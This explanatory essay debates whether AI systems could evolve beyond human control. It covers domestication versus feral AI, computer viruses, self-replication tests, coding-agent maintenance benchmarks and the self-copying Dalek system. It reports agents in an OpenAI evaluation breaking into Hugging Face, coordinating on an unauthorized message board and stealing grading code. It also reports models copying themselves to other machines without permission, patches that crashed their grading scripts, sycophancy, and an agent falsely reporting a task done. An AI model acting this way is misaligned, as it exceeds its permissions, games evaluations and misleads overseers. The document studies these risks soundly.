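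Aviation is a favourable comparison because crashes are widely reported, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI system gave a plausible but wrong answer. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is unusually opaque, but they reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding heredity, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. However, breeding without understanding works best when bad results are easy to notice, as when a poisonous potato makes people ill soon after they eat it.

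### Many breeders or none

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the opposing case in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their abstract defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may emerge soon. In their ecosystem scenarios, where nobody chooses which systems reproduce, they expect cheating, parasitism and deception, which appear even in very simple systems such as Tierra. An evolving AI could therefore become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

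A press statement from the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium (KVAB), of which Steels is a member, goes further than the paper, which is about conditions that might soon hold. *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026) asserts that AI agents can already multiply, launch themselves on the internet and produce variants, and that Darwinian evolution inevitably follows.

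Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication assumes a central authority that doesn't exist. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model, alter it and pass it on. Many users, hobbyists and competitors therefore influence which versions spread, and the researchers think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. A firm may select for docility, but a social media platform can then select for engagement, and a criminal can select for skill at carrying out attacks.

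Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without a central plan, each making their own choices, often without thinking about heredity. Their conflicting tastes produced many kinds of dog instead of one ferocious kind. A chatbot that someone tunes to be addictive is harmful in the way cigarettes are, because a person wanted the harm or profited from it.

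This is right about traits that people want, but people's choices can also select for traits that nobody wants. Doctors don't want resistant bacteria, yet they select for them whenever they prescribe antibiotics. Boudry himself lists sycophancy among the effects of domesticating AI, though few people would deliberately choose a sycophantic model. Users prefer answers they like, and this selects for models that tell them what they want to hear. The number of selectors seems less important than whether they can see what they are selecting for.

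Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have another objection to the farmyard comparison. Developers choose AI systems for cognitive ability, which affects whether people can control them, whereas breeders chose animals for their milk or fur, which did not. Boudry answers that developers have improved chess computers for decades, far beyond the best human players, without making them harder to control. This is a good example against the idea that cleverness automatically brings a desire for power, but it is less reassuring about agents with access to a web browser and a command line, because a chess program can only choose moves.

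Their best argument is that if control fails even slightly, attempts to remove an evolving program favour the versions that are hardest to remove. In an invented example, a program doubles its numbers every week, and a weekly scan then deletes 60% of the copies. A thousand copies become two thousand, the scan leaves 800, and the population keeps shrinking by a fifth each week. Now suppose one extra copy has a change that lets it evade the scan more often, so that the scan deletes only 40% of its descendants. They increase by a fifth each week (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). After twenty weeks, about 12 copies of the original remain, along with about 38 of the variant, which keeps multiplying despite the scan.

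However, the scan did not create the variant. If every copy had been identical, the scan would have wiped the program out, so the argument applies only to software that varies in ways its copies inherit.

Boudry accepts the argument for any AI that has "gone feral", meaning that it reproduces without human control. He thinks this will probably happen, through accident or malice, and that such systems would be very hard to eradicate. But he disagrees about what would follow, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and he expects a long arms race in which well-behaved AI systems help to hunt the feral ones. He admits that people drove many large mammals to extinction, but those animals had no comparably intelligent allies. A long arms race could still do great harm, just as antibiotic resistance kills a great many people even though it has not ended civilization.

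### The exchange of July 2026

*Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of Boudry's criticisms, appeared in PNAS in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that nobody could be confident how far away the danger was, and appealed to the precautionary principle. They wrote that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible.

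In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power left countries burning coal, and Denmark and Britain were among the countries that held back the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He allows that a special rule for catastrophes might be reasonable, and both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They may still disagree about ordinary AI development. The press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, calls for centralized control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", which, taken literally, would be hard to reconcile with letting anyone copy and modify an open-weight model.

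Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself could go wrong. As systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. A simple calculation supports this. Even if a system passes a thousand independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, since a system with that rate would still pass them all about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If people used it a million times a day, it could fail three thousand times daily. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour. They did, but a dog breeder's mistakes usually harm one household at a time, whereas a faulty AI model may be running in millions of places at once.

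The two sides disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive systems gain leverage over people, which could help them acquire other abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kinds of text that people write. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver. False eyes on a moth's wings help it survive to breed, but a language model's spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich argued that a model can hide selfish aims from its testers only if it already has some, so the argument from deception assumes the selfishness it sets out to explain.

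The reasoning is circular if deception means hiding a motive, but software can get past a test without having a motive. GenProg's patches had no aims, and some survived by crashing the script meant to grade them. Developers decide which models to release partly by testing them, and they build later models on what worked in earlier ones. A model that does well by exploiting a flaw in the tests can therefore pass on more of its features to later models. This is far less than the long history of selection that shaped the moth, but it ties a system's spread to its success at misleading people.

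The last dispute was over *Evolvable AI*'s question about whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people already knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have constrained them with better regulation. The phrase is therefore not evidence that AI has reached any particular stage of evolution.

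A more useful contribution came from outside the quarrel. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, pointed out that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and ecology unless they can measure it. They proposed checking a deployed AI system for five properties:

- it can copy itself or start new instances without human help;
- its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist in later versions;
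- it has some means of producing variants, such as rewriting or merging code;
- something selects among them, whether a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid deletion;
- it can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or rented computers.

They also want developers to record which version of a prompt or memory came from which, so that an inspector can trace its descent. This shifts the argument from AI in general to what a particular system does.

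### Would a self-sufficient AI have to evolve?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that natural selection would take over even if an AI escaped human control altogether, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could plan its own changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (November 2026) distinguishes between Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing models or agents, Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned, and agent-directed evolution, in which the agents themselves decide where to focus their search for improvements. Boudry and Friederich expect an escaped superintelligence to be mainly agent-directed.

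Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the limits of controlling AI, argue that no amount of planning would prevent Darwinian evolution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AI that doesn't need people has to make replacement parts and copy its code onto them.
2. The parts and the code vary, and some variants last longer or lead to more copies. Even a single AI in charge of everything is therefore a population.
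3. Among an enormous number of variants, at least some will have an advantage, so selection takes place.
4. The AI cannot predict everything its variants will do in a complicated world, so it cannot reliably remove the ones that drift from its aims.
5. Machines need different conditions from people and can survive harsher ones. Selection will favour variants that change the world to suit machines, and people will eventually die out.

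The first three steps are plausible but establish very little. A variant with an advantage may still not spread if something is removing it. If a variant leaves 10% more copies in each round, but the AI's checks delete more than about 9% of them, its numbers fall. Human bodies are populations in the same sense, since their cells vary, divide and compete. Uncontrolled selection among cells leads to cancer, yet most bodies suppress it for decades.

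An AI might also copy itself too accurately to evolve. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recommends that manufacturing machines that build copies of themselves reproduce the same design exactly in every generation, without mixing designs. Software could do the same by comparing every copy with a stored reference and repairing any difference.

Landry and Ellen have a good answer to this. A reference copy can correct a flipped bit, but a self-sufficient AI has to keep learning, which means deliberately changing its code. The reference cannot show which changes will turn out to be mistakes. A critic can reply that the AI could keep its aims and checks in a fixed core and let only the rest learn. The core would still have to recognize harmful changes elsewhere, and whether it could do this well enough depends on how fast variants arise and how many the checks catch.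 Landry and Ellen provide neither figure. They have shown that such an AI would have to manage drift, but not that it would fail to do so.

They are least convincing about timing. They expect human extinction within a few hundred years of such an AI existing, partly because energy use has grown exponentially for about a thousand years. If it kept growing at that rate, they say, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under four hundred years. Lanier's remark about dinosaurs who extrapolated their own growth applies here. Some critics accept that selection would operate on a large enough AI over a long enough time, but suspect that its effects would be too small to measure before the sun dies. Neither side has calculated how fast selection would act, so both timescales are guesses.

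### What computer viruses have done

Computer viruses and worms have been spreading without permission since the 1980s. A comment on Boudry's website calls them a natural experiment that has run on billions of machines without bringing down civilization. They are feral by Boudry's definition, because nobody controls their copying once they are released. They face severe selection, since antivirus programs delete every copy they recognize. If copying and selection were enough for open-ended evolution, they should have evolved that way by now.

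Most computer viruses have no source of heritable variation, so Boudry and Friederich list them among their marginal cases. Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször reached a similar view in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2008), a study of how malicious software had changed. Adami is the physicist behind Avida, and Péter Ször was an antivirus researcher. Some viruses rewrite themselves each time they spread, but programmers wrote the routine that does this, and it changes only how the code looks to a scanner, not what the virus does. New behaviour came from programmers responding to what defenders were doing. The three researchers argued that malware could in principle evolve new behaviour by itself, and presented this as a future danger.

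Some variants of computer viruses did arise by chance. In the 1990s many viruses were written in Microsoft Word's macro language and spread inside documents. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev found that copying errors sometimes altered these viruses, and that the altered viruses could still spread and pass on the error. An alteration might help a virus evade a scanner that detected only the exact original. Heritable variation therefore arose in the wild without anyone writing it. But most of these errors seem to have been damage that a virus could survive, much like the neutral mutations that Schulte and colleagues counted, and there is no sign that they built up into a new ability.

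Computer viruses therefore support Boudry and Friederich on one point, since ordinary programs did not become an evolving species when they escaped human control. They also support part of what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say about control. Better scanners led to viruses that were harder to find, although people made most of the improvements to the viruses.

This history is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. Viruses stayed manageable at least partly because each useful change had to wait for a programmer, but an AI agent can write programs itself. In the experiment by Brownlee and colleagues, even GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits passed a program's tests far more often than random edits did. A self-spreading program that contained or could access a capable model would have the supply of workable variations that viruses have lacked.

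### Agents that copy themselves

To evolve without a human breeder, an AI program would first have to copy itself, and evaluators have been testing whether AI agents can. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate abilities an agent would need. The institute concluded that the models of the time did not pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. They managed many of the tasks but had trouble keeping copies running for long.

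Other evaluators reported complete copies. Pan and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate, and that some did so without being explicitly told to. Müller and colleagues cite this result along with a 2026 study in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there without authorization. Researchers arranged the conditions of these experiments, so the results are evidence of what the systems can do, not of how often copies would survive on the internet, where people would try to remove them.

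Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but they regard it as opening the way to an ecosystem scenario. For that to happen, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited, and the differences would have to affect how many copies each one left. If an agent makes a thousand perfect copies of itself, selection has no differences to act on. But an agent that keeps notes, rewrites its prompt and passes both on to its copies would supply variation at once, without changing the underlying model.

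### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together outside their instructions took place in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

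A reader commenting on Boudry's essay took the break-in as proof that the distinction between domesticated and feral AI no longer held. The reader saw the agents' use of many short-lived computing environments as a strategy of self-preservation and replication.

Rana and Singh's list gives a more mixed result. The agents clearly had access to their surroundings, far more than OpenAI intended. There were many of them, and they could write code, so they had the means to produce variants. They also passed on what they learned. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

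But the reported findings do not describe reproduction with inheritance. OpenAI's evaluation supplied the agents, and starting a temporary computing environment is not the same as leaving a descendant. Nor is there any report that agents that were better at the attack produced more agents like themselves, so selection in Lewontin's sense was missing too. The agents acted for days in ways nobody had asked for, which gave them a great deal of operational autonomy, but they were not an evolving population.

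The message board fits the old categories worst. An agent could use a method that another agent had discovered without descending from that agent or otherwise resembling it. Hendrycks could count this as retention, since he includes imitation. Boudry and Friederich would call it horizontal transmission and regard it as less Darwinian. But if the methods are what spread, the population to watch may be the messages rather than the agents. A useful message can pass through hundreds of agents in a day, and each of them can improve it before posting it again.

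## Who keeps software and hardware working

A message that spreads from agent to agent lasts only as long as the computers that carry it. Any program that copies itself has the same weakness, because it can spread only while its software runs and its chips have power. At present, people do most of the work of maintaining the software and powering the chips.

Most programs become useless after some years if nobody maintains them, because the world around them changes. A ten-year-old program would still produce the same results on its original computer, cut off from the internet. But when a bank introduces a new kind of login, a program that fetched statements from it can no longer log in. When someone publishes a flaw in a widely used component, every program that contains it becomes unsafe. When a government changes a tax rate, a payroll program keeps running without errors but pays everyone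 the wrong amount. Even the date can break a program, since many older ones count the seconds since the start of 1970 in a space that will fill up on 19 January 2038. Lanier's "planet of helpdesks" was a forecast of how much work it would take to keep up with such changes.

### Lehman's laws

In the late 1960s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman began studying how large programs change, and he eventually stated his findings as eight laws. The laws apply only to what he called E-type programs, which are part of some human activity, as payroll software is. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is not E-type. Once it is correct, it stays correct, whereas payroll software may need updating when tax law changes.

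In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (2013), Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues tested those laws on glibc, a free library that Linux programs use for basic jobs such as opening files. They analysed the project's record of changes from 1991 to 2011.

| Law | What it states | Result for glibc |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | A program must keep adapting or it becomes less satisfactory | Held: frequent changes throughout |
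| Increasing complexity | Changes make a program more complex and harder to change, unless people work to prevent it | The typical file grew until about 1998, then hardly at all |
| Self-regulation | Feedback regulates how a program evolves | Not testable from the records |
| Organizational stability | The rate of work on a program tends to stay constant | Held roughly within each phase |
| Familiarity | The need to stay familiar with a program limits its growth | Unclear: growth was steady for years, then stopped |
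| Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users | Held until the last phase |
| Declining quality | Quality seems to decline unless people adapt the program to its surroundings | Not testable from the records |
| Feedback system | Evolution involves feedback at many levels and among many participants | Not testable from the records |

Continuing change has the best support. Even after glibc stopped growing, programmers went on fixing bugs and adapting it to new kinds of computer. The records can't show what would have happened if they had stopped, but an episode from 1992 gives some idea. The developers of Linux were unhappy with glibc's direction, so they copied it and maintained the copy themselves. Most Linux systems returned to the original only after a new version in 1996 met their needs.

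The law of increasing complexity is hard to refute because it makes an exception for work done to keep complexity down. If a program's complexity stays level, programmers may have been doing that work. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues thought this might have happened in glibc, but they would have had to go through the changes one by one to find out. They also measured complexity by file length, which is only a rough guide.

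For most of those two decades, no more than six people a month entered changes into a library that nearly every Linux system came to rely on. One project can't establish a general rule, but this one shows that a great deal of software may depend on very few people to keep it from slowly decaying.

In Lehman's laws, "evolution" means change made by programmers, who decide what a program needs and write it. This is more like repeated surgery on one animal than like a species changing over generations. The 1992 split of glibc was closer to Darwinian evolution, because for a few years two variants existed side by side and the makers of Linux systems chose between them.

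### How soon an unattended program breaks

Most modern programs rely on components that other people maintain, known as dependencies. Suppose a program has 100 of them, and each has a 2% chance per year of changing in a way that breaks the program. The chance that none of them breaks it in a given year is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the owner does nothing, the chance that the program runs for five years without breaking is about 1 in 24,000 (0.98⁵⁰⁰). With only ten dependencies, the chance of a year without a break would be 82%.

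These figures are invented, and they assume that breaks happen independently. Real breaks often come in clusters, for example when a new version of a programming language breaks many components at once. Clustering makes years with few or no breaks more common, but it also makes bad years worse.

The owner can also freeze the dependencies by keeping private copies of the versions that worked. This prevents breaking changes, but it also blocks security fixes and doesn't help with the bank's new login.

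### Early attempts to hand over the work

By the early 2000s, administrators could no longer keep up with large computer systems by adjusting them by hand. IBM's answer was autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat without conscious effort. The idea, as Cámara (2026) recounts in *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System*, was to move administrators' decisions into automatic feedback loops while people set the overall objectives. In the standard version, the loop has four steps. For a slow website they might go like this:

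1. *Monitor.* The software measures how long the site takes to answer and gets three seconds.
2. *Analyse.* It compares this with a target of one second and finds that the servers are overloaded.
3. *Plan.* It chooses to start two more servers.
4. *Execute.* It starts them, and then measures again.

This is adaptive autonomy within narrow limits. People chose the one-second target and wrote the list of possible remedies. If the site is slow because a supplier has changed the format of its data, more servers won't help, and nothing in the loop can rewrite the code that reads the data.

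In *Conscientious Software* (2006), Gabriel and Goldman, two researchers at Sun Microsystems, objected that programs changed only "back at the factory", where developers turned users' complaints into the next version. They proposed that each program should carry its own source code and tests, test itself continually, repair its own errors and keep adjusting its installation as its surroundings changed. One part of the program would do the work and another would keep the program running. They also borrowed Lanier's phenotropic approach, so that a slight mismatch between two components would no longer stop both.

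Gabriel and Goldman noted that Tandem Computers, which specialized in reliable machines, had traced many failures to mistakes in the specifications. Better repair methods alone can't remove this difficulty, because a program that tests itself against a mistaken specification will restore the wrong behaviour. Gabriel and Goldman's own plan still relied on people at first. The software would send what it learned about its users to the developers, and "later or someday" it would use this knowledge to adapt itself.

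### AI agents as maintainers

LLM agents can write new code for situations nobody foresaw, an ability both projects lacked. They are good at repairing a single bug, but a maintainer also has to deal with the consequences of earlier repairs. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can do this.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 stretches of history from real Python projects, averaging 233 days and 71 changes each. An agent starts with the old version of the code and has up to twenty rounds to make it pass the new version's tests. In each round, one copy of the model studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another writes the code.

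The researchers counted how often a model completed a whole task without breaking a test that had passed before. Most of the 20 models did this in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did it in more than half. These scores look worse than the models' performance in any one round because the risk of breaking something accumulates. If a task takes all twenty rounds and each round carries the same independent risk, a model that breaks something in 7% of rounds will finish about a quarter of its tasks cleanly (0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23). To finish half of them cleanly, it would have to break something in only about 3.4% of rounds. The measure also counts damage that the agent repairs in the next round, as human programmers often do. Newer models from each company always scored higher than older ones on the benchmark's main measure, and the largest gains came from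 models released in 2026.

The agents in SWE-CI begin with code that people designed, but *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own code. One of its 36 problems starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages require support for other programming languages, more complicated patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone may have to rebuild most of it. The agents get a written description at each stage but never see the tests. They solve a stage only if their program passes its tests and all the tests from earlier stages.

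No agent completed any problem, and the best solved 14.8% of the stages. The code also deteriorated. In 77% of the runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated, and in about as many the code became more repetitive. Human projects deteriorated too, but less often and by less. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline.

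Progress on the strict measure has been slow. By late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard with 16.3%, although a version of that model wrote code that was about half as repetitive as the earlier leader's. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most basic tests in 74% of stages, so agents usually get the main function working but miss unusual cases or break something older. The leaderboard includes no human programmers, who might also do badly if they never saw a test or heard from a user.

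Coding agents' trouble with long projects may come more from errors in their earlier work than from untidy code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice, once starting from code that human developers had changed and once from code that the agent itself had changed. Agents solved the task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own work. Two-thirds of the time, that work already failed tests from earlier tasks. The agents could not see those tests, and nobody had asked them to fix the failures. When the agents' earlier work passed all those tests and the next task was not already done, the disadvantage disappeared.

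This suggests a simple remedy, running all the old tests after every change and repairing any failure before going on. This works only if the tests cover what matters, and in this experiment human developers or the researchers had supplied them. Each sequence also had only three changes, and clutter may take more changes than that to do harm. In SWE-CI, 12 of the 20 models broke tests more often as the rounds went on. Chen and colleagues suspect a different cause, that agents finish the easy requirements first and resort to trial and error on the hard ones.

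### Who writes the code and who approves it

Anthropic and Google already use AI to write most of their new code, despite these scores. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, up from the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). The head of Anthropic's coding tool said in January that AI wrote all of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

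These percentages measure who produces the changes. Engineers at Anthropic still chose the work, reviewed the changes and decided which to accept, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Google's figure likewise covers code that its engineers approved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't show eight times as much progress, because agents tend to write more code than a job needs, and people or machines have to maintain all of it.

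People's share in directing the work is also shrinking, though it started higher. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude did not lead the other three quarters or so, even though Anthropic has an unusually strong reason to hand work to it.

Elsewhere, code review has become the slow step. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but output rose by less than productivity did. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

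This kind of bottleneck shows that firms still want people to check the code, but it doesn't show that only people can. If agents' mistakes became rare enough, many firms would probably stop accepting the delay. Approval can also stop being a real check while it is still required. Cámara warns that a team that lets agents complete successive changes may gradually lose its understanding of its own software, even if every change is sound. He therefore suggests sometimes involving a person when the agents don't need one. His evidence is a simulation with invented numbers, which shows that this policy could be worthwhile but not how often it would be.

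### A machine that repairs and copies itself

In all these cases, the files, the tests and the rules for accepting changes lie outside the agent. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an attempt to put them inside the agent. Dalek is a software system that contains a complete description of itself and can install new parts and start copies of itself as separate programs.

The design comes from John von Neumann, who in 1948 worked out how a machine could build another like itself. A machine would have trouble copying itself by inspecting its own moving parts, because they would change during the inspection, so von Neumann gave it a fixed written description instead. One component reads the description and builds what it specifies, another copies the description without interpreting it, and a controller puts the copy into the new machine and starts it. The machine can also carry extra equipment that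 plays no role in the copying. In Dalek, this equipment is an LLM that writes new parts and a tester that tries them out.

Xie ran several experiments, including these:

| Problem | What Dalek did | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| It had no tool for reading and writing files | Wrote one, installed it, used it and passed it on to a copy | The task, and a prompt that named the tool |
| It had lost the part that controls copying | Wrote a replacement, which the next two generations inherited | A specification of how the part must behave |
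| A bug kept it from restarting a neighbouring Dalek | Replaced the faulty part and restarted the neighbour | The diagnosis, the old code and regular clock signals |
| Xie had deleted the records of one section | Rebuilt the section from the description | A restart |

In the second and most impressive experiment, Xie removed the part of Dalek that controls copying, confirmed that Dalek could no longer reproduce, and gave it a specification for the part but not the old code. Four minutes later Dalek had a working replacement with different code from the original. Dalek then produced a copy, which used the inherited part to produce another.

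Whether the LLM built a working file tool depended heavily on its instructions. At first, it wrote a single-use part with the task built into it, never ran it and reported that it was done. Xie then changed the prompt to ask for a general tool, and the next attempt succeeded. Each LLM experiment was run only once, so the results show that these repairs are possible but not how often they work.

Dalek has some adaptive autonomy, since it can rebuild itself while running. But Xie states that people supplied the goals and diagnoses and decided what counted as a repair. Dalek also can't recover from some failures, such as when the part that receives requests for new parts fails without a successor, because no request to replace it can get through.

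Dalek does not copy its most complicated component, the LLM, which runs on another company's computers. Its offspring inherit a short program that contacts the LLM. If the company closed that service, every generation would simultaneously lose the ability to write new parts. Xie suggests that later versions could gradually take over training their own models, but that would require far more hardware than the single computer used in these experiments.

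Xie calls the inheritance of new parts "self-evolution". It meets only part of Lewontin's definition, because inherited parts did not cause any Dalek to leave more copies than another. The experimenter decided when each copy appeared.

### Chips, power and cooling

Hardware wears out, and failures are frequent in large data centres. If a data centre has 10,000 processors and 5% of them fail each year, one will fail about every eighteen hours. Software can detect the failure and move the work to another processor, so users may never notice. If nobody replaced any processors, half would still be working after thirteen and a half years.

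The data centre itself would stop long before that. Thousands of processors share the same pumps, power lines and transformers, so a failure in one of these can stop them all at once, including the spares. Backup generators usually hold enough fuel for a few days at most, and then somebody has to deliver more.

A computer can last much longer if its designers build it to run without maintenance. The space probe Voyager 1 has run since 1977 without anyone touching its hardware, on electricity from decaying plutonium. When a memory chip failed in 2023, engineers on Earth diagnosed the fault and moved the affected code to another part of the memory. Voyager therefore hardly depends on people for hardware repairs, but it still needs them to repair its software. Its power supply also weakens every year, so it isn't self-sufficient in energy.

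Making new chips is harder still. A handful of factories make the most advanced ones, using machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. ASML buys parts from a large network of suppliers, and all of these companies need staff, roads and electricity. An AI system that designs a better chip therefore still needs this whole supply chain to make it.

### Robots that build robots

If people didn't do the physical work, robots would have to. Researchers who try to evolve real robots have learned a lot about the obstacles, because evolution requires a machine that can repeatedly produce new bodies.

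Eiben (2021) concluded in *Real-World Robot Evolution* that nobody had yet built a complete system of this kind. A 3D printer can make a robot's frame, but it can't print good motors or logic boards, so people or other machines have to make these beforehand and fit them. In one project that evolved swimming robot fish, building each generation by hand took days to weeks. In another, a robotic arm glued ready-made cubes into bodies, sometimes without human help. Those robots could do little except move, and an external computer controlled them.

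Robots are slow to build, which limits how much evolution can achieve with them. A population of digital organisms can go through thousands of generations in the time a laboratory takes to build a few robots, so a population of robots has to improve after far fewer trials. Many researchers evolve their robots in a simulation and build only the best designs. The built robots often show a "reality gap", performing worse than expected because the simulation left out something about real floors or motors.

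Inheritance can also give a robot a body and a controller that don't match, a problem that programs seldom have. If the body comes from one combination of the parents' features and the controller from another, a robot might be born with a leg that its controller cannot move. Eiben argues that every newborn robot therefore needs a period of learning, followed by a test, before it may reproduce.

Eiben classifies such systems by whether people help with selection and whether they help with reproduction. At one extreme, engineers breed robots in a mock rainforest, stop when they get a good one and manufacture it. At the other, robots on a distant planet build and select their successors without help, adapting as conditions change. This would be an ecosystem scenario with physical robots. Even there, Eiben allows for an "organ bank" of processors, motors and cameras that people made in advance.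 The robots could evolve freely until the bank ran out. Robots have improved since 2021, but they would still need a store of parts unless they could also make them.

### What self-sufficiency would take

If everyone disappeared tomorrow, most data centres would stop within days or weeks, when the fuel ran out or the power grid failed. A few solar-powered computers might run for years, but they would not replace themselves. To keep going indefinitely without people, machines would have to run mines, factories and power stations, repair the robots that worked there, and produce at least as many working parts as they wore out.

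Xie's paper suggests a more practical version, which requires everything that affects a machine's claimed abilities to be either part of the machine or on a stated list of outside support. One could keep such a list for any AI system and track which items disappear. For an AI company in 2026, writing code is coming off the list very quickly. Reviewing code is coming off more slowly, partly because companies choose to keep people involved. Deciding what the software is for remains on the list because a payroll program, for example, has to follow tax laws and contracts that people make.

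The physical requirements have barely changed, and progress in AI increases some of them. A programmer with an ordinary laptop could once correct the tax rate in a payroll program. If the owner relies on an AI agent instead, the correction also needs a data centre full of working chips and technicians to replace those that fail.

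## The people inside systems called autonomous

When an AI agent corrects a payroll program, people usually credit the agent and don't mention the technicians who keep its data centre running. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, the computer ethicists Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argue that this leaves out part of the AI system. They distinguish a computational artefact, such as a program or a robot, from an AI system, which is the artefact together with the people and institutions that make it useful. They call the failure to notice those people "sociotechnical blindness".

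### The trading program and the stock exchange

Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on a fixed list of criteria. When two companies tie, one version of the program messages its owner to ask which to buy, and another breaks the tie itself, alphabetically or at random. They call the second version more autonomous. In their definition, an artefact is autonomous to the extent that it determines its course of action while running, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without help, but it doesn't qualify because its programmer fixed every step in advance. Their definition roughly matches operational autonomy, which they grant that machines have.

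A trading program cannot buy a share alone. In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio contrast such a program with a stock exchange. Someone has to connect the program to the exchange, and people have to accept its message as a purchase. Johnson and Verdicchio compare forecasts of AI without people to an exchange where bots keep trading after everyone who wanted to make money has gone. They conclude that AI "always and only operates in combination with people and social institutions".

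Share trading suits this argument unusually well because a purchase, like a marriage or an election result, exists only if people recognize it as one. Much of what machines do doesn't depend on such recognition. A robot vacuum picks up dust in an empty house whether or not anyone thinks of it as cleaning. Johnson and Verdicchio rightly point out that a drone strike counts as an act of war because of what it means to governments, but the missile destroys the building whatever anyone calls it. Their argument from meaning therefore applies to some activities but doesn't settle the question for others.

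Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that people set the limits of what a machine can do. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that kills whoever tries to unplug it. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that somebody would first have to give the robot an arm, sensors and software to control them. They mention a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn to use online banking.

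This was more reassuring in 2017, when few programs could write their own commands. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stayed within the limits of their hardware and software, as every machine must, but those limits are very wide for an agent that can write and run code. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face.

Johnson and Verdicchio's main conclusion, about responsibility, doesn't depend on the argument about limits. They concede in *AI Anxiety* that "inadequately bounded" AI could escape human control, and they would hold the people who built and released it responsible. That is reasonable, but their concession means a system can have people in it and still be out of their control.

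### Mindell's three myths

David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, came to a similar view after years of working with robots. Hathaway's review of Mindell's 2015 book, *Our Robots, Ourselves*, lists three "myths" that Mindell rejects: that machines progress from direct human operation to remote operation and then to full autonomy, that they replace workers one for one, and that robots can operate entirely on their own. Mindell thinks automation changes what people do and where they do it, but does not remove them. He writes that "only a rock is truly autonomous" and that a machine that needed no human direction would be useless.

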